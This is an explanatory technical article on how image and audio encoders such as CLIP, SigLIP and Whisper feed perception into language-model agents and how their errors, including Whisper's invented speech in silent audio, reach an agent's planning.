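# Image and Audio Encoders in Language-Model Agents, and How Their Errors Reach Planning

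## What a perception encoder is and how an agent uses one

A perception encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a stretch of sound into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can compare or process. These vectors are called embeddings. Training places the embeddings of similar inputs close together, so two photographs of mugs get nearby vectors and a photograph of a dog gets a distant one. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions and a robot or a program carries them out. The agent needs an encoder because a text-only language model cannot take in pixels or sound waves.

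Two OpenAI models recur throughout the literature. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders that place images and short texts in one shared space. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, which encodes speech and then writes it out as text. Both designs are still in use. For example, *OmniFysics* (2026) feeds a language model the outputs of Whisper-large-v3 and SigLIP2, a CLIP-style image encoder.

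### One cycle, from sensor to action

A household robot's owner might say, "Do not bring the blue mug, bring the glass," when a blue mug, a glass and a white bowl are on the kitchen table. The robot's microphone records a waveform, and its camera records a grid of pixels. Whisper converts the waveform to a spectrogram, which shows the energy in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Its encoder then turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors. An image encoder typically cuts the picture into square patches and produces a vector for each.

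In many systems, the perception stage produces a written observation as text or structured fields, such as a transcript or a list of objects with their positions. The planner, the language model that chooses the agent's next action, then reads this observation. A pipeline in which one model writes an observation and a second model acts on it is called a cascade.

*Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot similar to the one in the kitchen, a Toyota Human Support Robot that their student team prepared for the RoboCup@Home competition. Whisper turns the spoken command into text. A language model receives that text with a description of the robot's role, information about the environment and a list of 12 skills, and plans a sequence of skills. For "Bring me the cup on the desk", it selects `move`, `find_obj` and `grasp`.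 The robot uses its camera during `find_obj`, when object detectors locate the item. The team trained one detector, YOLO11, on known objects. Another, Grounding DINO, takes a text description and returns a box around whatever matches it. In this robot, a mishearing corrupts the plan itself, whereas a visual error appears when the robot tries to carry out the plan.

Other systems pass no text between perception and planner. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built a model named LLaVA that takes the vectors Z from CLIP's image encoder and multiplies them by a trained matrix W:

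H = W · Z

Each vector in H has the same length as the language model's word embeddings, so the model can process it alongside words. A patch embedding converted in this way is called a visual token, and the small trained network that converts it (here just the matrix W) is called the connector. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images, usually through an encoder and a connector. When such a model runs an agent, the planner is part of the same network that receives the visual tokens.

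*MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 9 billion parameters that applies the scheme to both images and audio. Its image encoder produces 1,024 vectors for each slice of a picture, and a connector compresses these to 64 tokens for the language model. Its audio encoder, taken from Whisper Medium, produces 50 vectors a second, which a second connector reduces to 10 tokens a second.

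A few recent models have no separate encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them, Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small, where patches of pixels and short windows of sound enter the language model after only light processing. In the first 12 of Gemma-4 12B's 48 layers, the internal vectors for an image or an utterance were nearly the same whatever other input came with it. The researchers conclude that the early layers act as an implicit encoder. If they are right, the question of what an encoder loses applies to these models too, although they have no separate component that an engineer could take out and test.

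The motors carry out the planner's choice, such as driving to the table. The robot moves, its view changes, and the sensors deliver new input for the next cycle. Designers choose how often this cycle repeats. Cui and colleagues divide time into chunks, and in each chunk their model takes in the new visual and audio tokens before it produces any output. They tried chunks of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 second and found that one second gave the best balance, since shorter chunks left the model too little information for stable decisions.

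### Notation

Write s for the true state of the world, ŝ for the perceived state that reaches the planner, g for the goal, and h for the history of earlier observations and actions. The planner is a function π, and the action a is

a = π(g, h, ŝ)

This condenses a scheme from Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. They model the agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical framework in which an agent can't access the state directly and must act on a belief about it built from observations. In their version, the next observation depends on both the world and the agent's last action. This fits the robot, whose camera records what is in front of it after each drive.

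A perception error changes the action only when

π(g, h, ŝ) ≠ π(g, h, s)

Suppose the robot's detector overlooks the white bowl. The perceived state is wrong, yet the robot picks up the glass either way. If the detector overlooks the glass, the planner may send the robot to search a cupboard, and the two sides of the formula come apart. (Many planners sample their output, in which case the comparison is between probabilities of actions rather than single actions.)

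For the spoken command, we define g as the standing goal of doing what the owner asks. The words she spoke are a fact about the world and belong to s, and the transcript belongs to ŝ. Cui and colleagues similarly treat requests as part of the environment that the model observes. If the command itself were the goal, a transcript that missed the word "not" would count as a new goal rather than a perception error.

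A fair comparison also has to limit s to what the sensors could have picked up. A glass behind a cereal box is missing from ŝ, but no encoder could have reported it. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder*, built a question-answering test from a campus robot's recordings and asked only about objects within the camera's field of view and within 40 meters. They also ran an oracle test, which replaces the perceived state ŝ with the true state s and leaves the planner unchanged, to see how much performance recovers.

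The formula compares the planner with itself, not with the right answer, and a planner can answer wrongly from a correct perceived state or correctly from a misleading one. Xu and Sankar gave a text-only Qwen2.5 language model a written list of detected objects. Of 98 wrong answers about the distance to the nearest object, 54 came from a correctly perceived state. For example, the list might give 4.2 meters, and the model would still pick the wrong distance band. On 310 other questions, the model answered correctly even though a fixed rule applied to the perceived state gave the wrong answer. *VLAN* (2026) sorts the runs of navigation models into four groups, by whether perception was right and whether the action was right. Runs in which both were wrong are hard to interpret. They give only an upper limit on the failures caused by perception, because a planner that fails on a wrong observation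 might also have failed on a correct one.

Errors can also persist in the history, h. If the robot lists the glass as a vase in its first cycle and stores the list, the wrong name stays in h. Correcting ŝ in the fifth cycle doesn't change h, so an experiment that repairs only the current observation can understate the early error's effect.

### Types of error

Lin and colleagues call any internal observation that differs significantly from the actual environment a perception hallucination, and they attribute it to either a faulty sensor or an encoder of limited capability. A finer division is more useful for planning, because a robot that overlooks a glass behaves differently from one that reports a glass that isn't there. A miss is something present that perception fails to report. A phantom object, which many papers call an object hallucination, is an object that perception reports but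 that is absent. A misidentification is something detected but given the wrong name or attribute; the table lists names and attributes separately.

| Error | Instance in the robot's perceived state | Likely effect on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The glass, in plain view, is not on the object list | The robot searches elsewhere or gives up |
| Phantom object | A second glass by the sink, where there is only a reflection | The robot may drive to the sink and grasp at nothing |
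| Misidentification (name) | The glass appears as "vase" | The robot goes on looking for a glass |
| Wrong attribute | The blue mug appears as "white mug" | None here, since the owner wants the glass |
| Wrong count | "Three mugs" where one stands | None here; it would matter if she had asked for all the mugs |
| Wrong position | The glass appears 10 centimeters left of its true place | The gripper closes on air or knocks over the mug |
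| Misheard words | "Do bring the blue mug, bring the glass" | The robot brings both |
| Invented words | "And the bowl", transcribed from the noise of a tap | The robot brings the bowl as well |

Most of these have documented counterparts. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a navigation agent that stood in front of the mirror it was told to find, failed to recognize it and moved away. Xu and Sankar got many phantom objects when they let a detector that accepts free-text categories add directly to their object list. In one frame, it reported 86 benches when there were none. In *Dive into the Scene* (2026), Xiao, Chen and colleagues asked a vision-language model for the color of the block in a robot arm's grip. The block was green, but the model's attention went to a yellow one nearby. They list hallucinated objects, omissions, wrong attributes and wrong counts as the perceptual failures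 that limit embodied decision making.

Papers classify errors differently, so their error counts are hard to compare. *AgentVQA* (2026) has a robotics error category for cases where the model mislabels an object although perception is "visually correct". Under the definitions above, that is a misidentification and therefore a perception error. A wrong object count can result from several missed or phantom objects, or a vision-language model can produce the number directly, without first listing the objects.

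### Two meanings of "encoder error"

CLIP produces vectors and scores, not text, so to label a picture, an engineer supplies candidate phrases such as "a blue mug", "a glass" and "a bowl". CLIP's text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and the label is the phrase whose vector is closest in angle to the image's vector, as measured by cosine similarity. A picture of a glass can get the label "a glass" only if that phrase is among the candidates. Some household robots use CLIP this way. According to *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025), TidyBot combines CLIP with the language model GPT-3.5 to match what its camera records to categories of objects for sorting.

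The full Whisper model recognizes speech with an encoder and a decoder. The decoder, which Radford and colleagues describe as "an audio-conditional language model", writes the transcript piece by piece from the encoder's vectors and the text so far. Fumoto and colleagues' robot uses the whole model, so it can receive a sentence that the decoder made up. MiniCPM-o 4.5 avoids this error because it keeps only the encoder of Whisper Medium, roughly 0.3 billion of that model's 769 million parameters, and interprets the vectors with its own language model.

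The phrase "encoder error" therefore covers two different faults. Either the vectors have lost a fact, or they contain it and a later step gets it wrong. That step may be a comparison with candidate labels, a decoder or a language model. When the robot's transcript reads "do bring the blue mug", the encoder may have lost a short syllable, or the decoder may have favored a likelier phrase over what the vectors contained. The transcript alone is not enough to tell which happened. Researchers separate the cases with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether they contain a given fact, such as that the mug is blue. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the fact, but not that the language model uses it.

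### The open disputes

Researchers disagree about whether errors in vision-language models arise because image encoders discard detail or because language models fail to use what the encoder recorded. They also disagree about how much perception matters in whole agents. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of agents that steer a camera by spoken-style instructions, identifies visual understanding as the main limit once the planner is strong. Counting perception failures as correct raised average accuracy from 66.2 to 82.0 percent. *HumanCLAW* (2026), which tests models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 on tasks that involve moving a body through a scene, concludes that perception "matters but is not the bottleneck" and attributes most failures to poor tracking of the agent's own body and position. The tasks explain part of the difference, because a camera agent does little besides look and so has fewer other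 ways to fail.

Researchers also disagree about the form in which perception should reach the planner. Xu and Sankar keep vision outside the language model and give the model text, which a person can inspect and correct. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) also separates scene reading from planning, so that perceptual mistakes stay in the first stage instead of compounding through the task. Cui and colleagues instead connect every stage through internal vectors, so that training can adjust all the stages together. An object list omits whatever its designers did not provide for. If it has no field for damage, for example, it can't include the fact that a glass is cracked, and the planner won't receive that information. Visual tokens might carry it, but nobody can check by reading them.

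Common accuracy measures don't separate errors that change what an agent does from errors that don't. The usual measure for speech is the word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions in a transcript divided by the number of words in the reference. The owner's command has nine words. If the transcript drops "not", the error rate is one in nine, about 11 percent, and the agent brings her the mug she refused. If the transcript turns "the glass" into "a glass", the error rate is the same, but the agent's action doesn't change. Accuracy figures for object lists have the same weakness, since an overlooked bowl lowers them as much as an overlooked glass. They also don't show whether an agent recovers from an error on its next look or builds later steps on it.

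## How CLIP turns an image into labels and tokens

### Training on captions

CLIP learned to recognize objects from captions rather than from categories assigned by hand. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, which was slow because people describe the same picture in many ways. They then switched to an easier task, called contrastive training, in which the network matches the images in a large batch to their captions. They measured progress on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 object categories. Predicting a caption's words without their order was three times as efficient as predicting the exact text, and matching was four times as efficient as that.

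Each batch held 32,768 pairs. CLIP's two encoders produce a vector for each image and each caption, and the software scales every vector to length one. Write xᵢ for the vector of image i and yⱼ for the vector of caption j. The dot product xᵢ·yⱼ is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A batch of N pairs gives N² cosines, of which N belong to true pairs. Training raises those N and lowers the rest by minimizing the loss

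L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log pᵢ + log qᵢ ]

pᵢ = exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ)

qᵢ = exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xⱼ·yᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of matching image i to its own caption rather than any other caption in the batch, and qᵢ is the probability of matching caption i to its own image. The loss is called symmetric because it weights both directions equally. The scale t sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the probabilities. Training adjusts t along with the encoders, but Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

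The loss for a pair depends on the other pairs in the batch. If no other caption mentions a mug, the encoders can match a picture of a blue mug to its caption without recording the color. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that Meta trained with the same kind of loss. Meta doubled the batch from about 32,000 pairs to 64,000 to include more near-matches, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 1.1 points on an average that includes harder image sets. Random batches still contain few near-matches, which may be one reason CLIP confuses some pairs of visibly different images.

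### From cosines to a name

When CLIP labels a new picture, the engineer's candidate phrases take the place of the batch of captions. This is called zero-shot labeling, because the model needs no training examples for the particular categories. If cₖ is the cosine between the image and phrase k, the probability of that phrase is

pₖ = exp(t cₖ) / Σₗ exp(t cₗ)

This formula is called the softmax. Suppose the robot's camera image, cropped to the glass on the kitchen table, has a cosine of 0.28 with "a photo of a glass", 0.26 with "a photo of a mug" and 0.21 with "a photo of a bowl". At a scale of 100, the exponents are 28, 26 and 21. Subtracting 28 from each doesn't change the probabilities, and the three terms become 1, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻⁷ ≈ 0.001. Their sum is about 1.136, so the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001.

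The denominator is the sum of the numerators, so the probabilities add up to one whatever is on the list. If the engineer forgot to list the glass, the same picture would give 0.993 for the mug and 0.007 for the bowl, so the wrong name would get a higher probability than the 0.88 the right name had before. Only the differences between the cosines matter, so 0.08, 0.06 and 0.01 would also give 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. A high probability therefore means that a phrase fits the picture better than the others on the list, even if none of them fits well.

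Radford and colleagues tested CLIP for bias on 10,000 photographs of faces. Their labels combined race and gender, and they added crime-related and non-human labels such as "thief" and "animal". With that list, CLIP put 35.0 percent of the children aged 3 to 9 in a crime-related or non-human category. Adding the label "child" reduced the figure to 4.3 percent without any change to the encoder.

Rejecting labels below a confidence threshold only partly solves the problem. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. CLIP labeled each one twice, first with all 1,000 category names available and then with the correct name removed, so every label in the second round was wrong. It got 31,023 right in the first round. The researchers then set the threshold just low enough to keep 95 percent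 of the correct labels. Only 46.2 percent of the labels that passed were correct, compared with 38 percent if every label had passed. A robot with a well-chosen list would meet fewer unlisted objects than this test contained, so a larger share of its accepted labels would be right. Adding names to the list made CLIP worse at both naming listed objects and rejecting unlisted ones.

The wording of the list also affects CLIP's accuracy. "Boxer" alone could mean a dog or an athlete, and putting each name into "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. CLIP also confuses similar descriptions. On surveillance images, it chose the right description 91.8 percent of the time, but only 51.1 percent when Radford and colleagues added a close alternative, such as "parking lot with red car" for a picture with a white car.

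### Scoring each label separately

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for every image and caption. Their model, SigLIP, minimizes

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + b) )

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The label zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. In a batch of 32,768, each image has one matching caption and 32,767 that don't match, so the researchers added a bias b and started it at −10, which puts nearly all scores close to zero at the outset. They were mainly after efficiency, since the sigmoid loss doesn't need a sum over the whole batch.

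For labeling, each phrase's score is σ(t cₖ + b), which doesn't depend on the other phrases on the list. With the same cosines, a scale t of 100 and an invented bias b of −27, "glass" scores 0.73, "mug" 0.27 and "bowl" 0.002. If "glass" is missing from the list, "mug" still scores 0.27, so a rule that requires at least 0.5 returns no label.

Engineers often give up this advantage. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that they typically run SigLIP's scores through a softmax when they classify images, which forces the probabilities to add up to one again. Even without the softmax, the gain is small. Miller and colleagues used the sigmoid score directly, and 52.1 percent of the labels above the threshold were correct, compared with 46.2 percent for CLIP. Most of that lead comes from SigLIP recognizing listed objects better, since 43 percent of its labels would have been correct with no threshold. Training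 is probably part of the reason the gain is small. Most of the mismatched captions in a batch describe something quite different from the image, so the model is rarely trained to reject "mug" for a picture of a glass.

### Three routes from vector to planner

The method that takes the least computation is to compare a similarity score with a threshold. The encoder pools its patch vectors into one vector for the whole picture or crop. The software scores how similar that vector is to the vector for a phrase such as "a glass on a table" and reports to the planner whether the score passed the threshold. Pooling keeps the general content of the picture but loses most of the information about where things are and how many there are. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP was weak at counting and that its results were close to random at detecting whether a small object was present in a surveillance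 image. This method suits questions about a whole scene, such as whether the robot is in a kitchen.

An open-vocabulary detector, such as the Grounding DINO model on the RoboCup robot, gives the planner object names, bounding boxes and confidence scores. In the CLIP-based designs that Miller and colleagues tested, the detector proposes regions, computes a vector for each and compares it with a list of phrases. The output preserves the position and number of objects, but only for those that match a phrase on the list.

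A detector also labels many regions in each picture, so it has many chances to give an unlisted object a wrong name. Most of these detectors have a "background" category for regions that match nothing on the list, but Miller and colleagues found that it wasn't enough to prevent these errors. When they gave seven detectors lists of only absent objects, the detectors produced between 20 and 300 wrong boxes per photograph on average. A reasonable confidence threshold would remove many of these, but when the researchers set the threshold to keep 95 percent of correct detections, at most about one in five accepted detections was correct. All seven detectors date from 2024 or earlier.

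Xu and Sankar therefore gave their open-vocabulary detector a minor role. Their two main detectors, trained on the robot's own surroundings, could add an object if either had at least 50 percent confidence or both had at least 35 percent. The open-vocabulary detector could add an object only if the main detectors had found nothing of that class. It also needed 60 percent confidence and could add at most two objects.

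The third route passes the patch embeddings to a vision-language model as visual tokens, with no pooling and no list of phrases. LLaVA's original connector was a single matrix. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, use a common successor with two matrices:

C(x) = W₂ GELU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

GELU is a simple curved function, and without it the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. In the main comparison, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 visual tokens, which the language model reads before the words of the prompt. The tokens can preserve positions, textures and attributes missing from a list of labels, but they have no confidence scores, so an engineer can't set a threshold on them.

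The connector can also lose information. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared images' nearest neighbors before and after this step and found that the rankings diverged by 40 to 60 percent. That doesn't prove a loss, because a connector can rearrange vectors without discarding information. The study also tried to reconstruct the original patch embeddings from the connector's output, and the patches it reconstructed poorly helped explain wrong answers about fine details. Many connectors also compress their input. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). With 16-pixel patches, each token covers a square 32 pixels wide, which may contain an entire mug at the far end of a room.

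### From frames to events

A planner may need information that no single frame can show, such as whether a mug has appeared on the table. Software that reports such events has to select frames, match objects across them and distinguish real changes from apparent ones.

Encoding every frame of a video takes a lot of compute, so Bolya and colleagues sample 8 evenly spaced frames from each clip. In a ten-second clip, that is one frame every 1.25 seconds, so if someone puts a mug down and picks it up again within a second, both events can fall between frames. Their encoder then averages the 8 frame embeddings into one vector. This works well for naming the activity in a clip, but the average is the same if the frames are reversed, so it doesn't indicate whether someone put a mug down or took it away.

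Vision-language models usually keep separate tokens for different moments, which preserves the order, but the encoder may leave all comparison between moments to the language model. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) measured attention, the mechanism by which a network combines information from different positions, in the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, one of Alibaba's open models. It found exactly zero attention between one group of frames and the next in all 32 layers, so the encoder describes each moment separately and any recognition of change has to happen later.

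In a detector-based system, tracking links the mug in one frame to the mug in the next. The rules resemble the one Xu and Sankar use to merge duplicates within a single frame. Their rule treats two detections as one object if the detections have the same name, lie within 2 degrees of each other as seen from the camera, and have estimated distances that differ by a factor of less than 1.3. A rule like this would merge a second mug placed just behind the first with it, and the second mug would be missing from the planner's input. With a stricter rule, if an arm blocks the view of the mug for a second, the tracker may treat the mug as a new object when it reappears and report it twice. A change of name from "mug" to "cup" has a similar effect, since one object seems to disappear and another to appear.

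Thresholds can also drop or duplicate an event. Suppose the detector's confidence that there is a mug on the table is 0.45, 0.52, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in five successive frames, and the software reports an arrival whenever the confidence rises above 0.50. It reports two arrivals for one mug, in the second and fourth frames, and a false departure in the third. If the software waits for two frames in a row above 0.50, it reports one arrival, in the fifth frame, but it would miss a mug visible in only one frame. Another common remedy is to use a lower threshold for departures, say 0.35. This gives a single arrival in the second frame, but if the confidence stays at 0.40 after someone takes the mug, the software never reports that it has gone.

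An error in reporting events can last longer than an error in an object list. The software rebuilds the list with every frame, so a mug missed in one frame may appear in the next list. A mug arrives only once, so if the software misses the arrival, a planner that receives only events may never receive any record of the mug.

### Image encoders in use in 2025 and 2026

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to SigLIP, which other developers use widely. It comes in four sizes, from 86 million to about 1 billion parameters. The researchers kept the sigmoid loss and added tasks that reward local detail. During training, a temporary decoder writes captions, predicts the box that a phrase refers to and describes the contents of a given box. In the last fifth of training, the encoder also has to match the features of a full image when it sees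 only part of the image or when half of the patches are hidden. At roughly 300 million parameters, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 75.5 percent for CLIP, 80.5 for SigLIP and 82.5 for SigLIP 2.

Bolya and colleagues kept to contrastive training for Meta's Perception Encoder and found that its best features for reading text, locating objects and estimating depth were in intermediate layers rather than at the output. The best layer varied by task. They then trained one version to bring the features useful to a language model to the output, and another to do the same for spatial tasks. Their finding complicates what counts as an encoder error, because a fact missing from the output vectors may still be present a few layers earlier.

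Alibaba's Qwen team has changed how it trains the image encoder between versions of its models. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that the team trained from scratch to accept pictures at their original resolution. Most of its layers combine information only within windows of 112 by 112 pixels, which reduces the computation needed for large pictures, and four layers cover the whole image. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the team first trained the encoder with a CLIP-style objective, then trained it together with the connector and the language model. For Qwen3-VL, the team started from Google's published SigLIP 2 weights and continued training. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists the same patch size and number of vision layers for the 2-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and the newer Qwen3.5.

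Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several encoder layers into the language model, a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that in Qwen's version the extra features use the same grid as the main ones, so they add information from other encoder layers but no higher resolution. The benefit is uncertain. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compared a model with and without DeepStack on ten measures. With DeepStack, five scores were higher, four were lower and one was the same, and the team left it out.

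The same team tested whether an encoder needs training with text by comparing a language-aligned Perception Encoder with DINOv3, which learns from images alone. DINOv3 is excellent at purely visual tasks, but the combined model learned slowly with it. The team concluded that efficient training still requires an encoder aligned with language.

An encoder's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to how well it will work in a vision-language model. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla kept a 7-billion-parameter language model and its training fixed and changed only the encoder. In one encoder family, MaxViT, ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.4 percent in the smallest version to 84.9 percent in the largest, while the combined model's score for locating objects fell from 15.8 to 10.8. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*,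 trained 210 small models by combining 70 encoders with three language models. Simple classification tests of the encoder alone had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.60 with the combined model's performance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A measure that compares the encoder's vectors with the language model's had correlations of 0.82 to 0.90.

All of these experiments depend on published weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't disclose what kind of image encoder their closed models use, how large it is or what data they trained it on. A customer who sends a picture to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 gets an answer but not the internal vectors, so they can't run a probe or swap the encoder. Xu and Sankar write that virtually every production model joins a contrastively trained encoder to a language model through a learned connector. For closed models, that claim is an inference from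 the open ones, and it may not hold, since Google's Gemma-4 12B has no separate encoder.

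## How Whisper turns sound into text, and why it invents speech

Whisper can pass a sentence that nobody spoke to the planner, because it generates text freely instead of choosing, as CLIP does, among phrases that an engineer supplies. This happens most often when the audio contains no speech.

### From sound to vectors

Whisper processes sound in 30-second windows. The software pads shorter recordings with silence, so a three-second command to the kitchen robot is followed by 27 seconds of silence. The software then converts the sound to 16,000 samples per second and computes the spectrogram from overlapping 25-millisecond slices. The frequency bands follow the mel scale, which separates low pitches more finely than high ones, as human hearing does. Taking the logarithm of the energy in each band keeps loud sounds from drowning out quiet ones. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a grid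 of 80 bands by 3,000 time steps.

Two convolution layers, which combine neighboring columns of the grid, halve its length to 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. A stack of transformer layers (32 in the largest model) then mixes information across the whole window. The encoder outputs 1,500 vectors even when the window contains no speech.

### From vectors to words

The decoder writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the format that Radford and colleagues designed, the sequence opens with control tokens for the start of the transcript, the language and the task, which is either transcription or translation. The text follows, and an end token closes it. At each step, the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the encoder's vectors x and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole transcript y is the product of these steps, as in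 the formula printed in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026):

P(y | x) = ∏ₙ P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Suppose the owner says "bring the glass" while a running tap partly masks the last word. The sound may fit "glass" and "class" equally well, but "glass" is more likely after "bring the", so the decoder outputs it. Radford and colleagues suspect that Whisper's robustness comes partly from such guesses.

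The same mechanism produces text when the tap runs and nobody speaks. The decoder has to choose a token at every step, and it leaves the transcript empty only if the end token comes first. Its choice depends on its training data, 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, point out that nobody curated this data by hand, so silence, noise or music may be paired with arbitrary text. The model can learn to associate such sounds with fluent sentences. Radford and colleagues found a related error during development. Whisper guessed speakers' names, almost always incorrectly, because many training transcripts named the person talking. A short round of further training on transcripts without names fixed the problem.

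A comparison in *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that the decoder is largely responsible. The paper tested two speech recognizers on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noise, each up to four seconds long. Whisper large-v3 produced output for 99.97 percent of the clips, while Conformer-CTC-Large, which has no such decoder, did so for 13.52 percent. A CTC model labels each moment of sound with a piece of text or a blank, so it can represent silence as a row of blanks. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the decoder's effect.

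Aparin and colleagues looked at the encoder instead. A linear classifier could predict from the encoder's vectors which speechless clips would make Whisper produce text, and it did better with vectors from deeper layers. The encoder's output therefore contains signs of the error before the decoder starts. But the classifier only distinguished speechless clips that led to text from those that didn't, so its success doesn't prove that the encoder records the absence of speech.

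### The checks around the decoder

Radford and colleagues included some speechless segments in training and taught the model to predict a special no-speech token for them. When Whisper runs, the software reads the probability of that token. They found that this number alone was not reliable enough, so the software discards a segment only if two conditions hold:

P(no speech) > 0.6 and (1/N) Σₙ log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x) < −1

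The second quantity is the average log probability of the N tokens in the transcript. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37 percent, so the rule does not discard text to which the decoder assigned a higher typical probability.

Invented text often has a high enough average log probability to be kept. Suppose that, over the noise of the tap, the decoder gives "thank" a probability of 0.30, "you" 0.95, and the end token 0.80. Only the first choice is uncertain, because "you" is easy to predict after "thank". The average log probability is about −0.49, so the software keeps the text even if the no-speech probability is 0.9. Aparin and colleagues add that the no-speech probability is often low for invented text, and then neither condition for discarding it is met.

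The software also checks for loops, in which the decoder repeats the same words. Repetitive text compresses well, so the software compresses each transcript with gzip. If the text shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, or its average log probability is below −1, the software tries again with more randomness in the choice of tokens. This catches "thank you" repeated twenty times but not a single invented "thank you for watching".

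The original software also uses beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial transcripts at each step instead of one. Radford and colleagues introduced it to reduce loops. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested large-v3 on speech with added noises and found invented text in 19.5 percent of files with one beam and 28.2 percent with five. From the shares they report, loops stayed at about 15 percent of files, while stock phrases rose from about 5 percent with one beam to 15 percent with five. This may be because beam search looks for the most probable text overall, and stock phrases are very probable.

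In Radford and colleagues' tests on seven collections of long recordings, the full set of checks lowered Whisper's average word error rate from 11.0 to 10.0 percent. One of them gives the decoder the text of the preceding window. That lowered the average slightly, but it raised the error on segments from a late-night television show from 4.61 to 6.16 percent. This context can also carry an invented sentence into the next window.

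All of these checks are in the software that runs the model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) notes that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has no settings for the no-speech, compression or log-probability thresholds. A developer who moves an agent's copy of Whisper to such a server may lose these checks even though the model is unchanged.

### Scoring a clip that contains no words

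Word error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. The reference transcript for a clip of running water has no words, so the rate is undefined. The insertion rate, which counts only added words, has the same denominator and is also undefined.

Pooling the clips avoids the division by zero, but the error rate then depends on an arbitrary mix of spoken and silent clips. Suppose the robot transcribes 100 nine-word commands perfectly and writes "thank you" for each of 100 silent clips. The pooled error rate is 200 inserted words divided by 900 spoken ones, or 22 percent. With 1,000 commands and the same silent clips it would be 2.2 percent, and without the silent clips it would be zero, although the robot would behave the same way in silence.

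Researchers measure invented speech by counting the share of speechless clips for which Whisper writes anything. One weakness of this measure is that it counts a stray "so" as much as an invented command. The results also depend on what counts as text. On 42 clips of room tone, Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9 percent and at least a punctuation mark for all of them.

### How often Whisper invents speech

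Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, studied the text Whisper invents when it transcribes recordings of real speech. The recordings were interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers split the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May. Inventions often differ from run to run, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper had written more than the speaker said, then checked those segments by hand.

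The researchers confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. The true figure may be higher, because the method misses any invention that came out the same both times. They judged 38 percent of the inventions harmful. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". In other transcripts, Whisper invented names, family relationships or illnesses, or added thanks to an audience for watching. Inventions were more common for people whose recordings contained more time without voice, a frequent symptom of aphasia.

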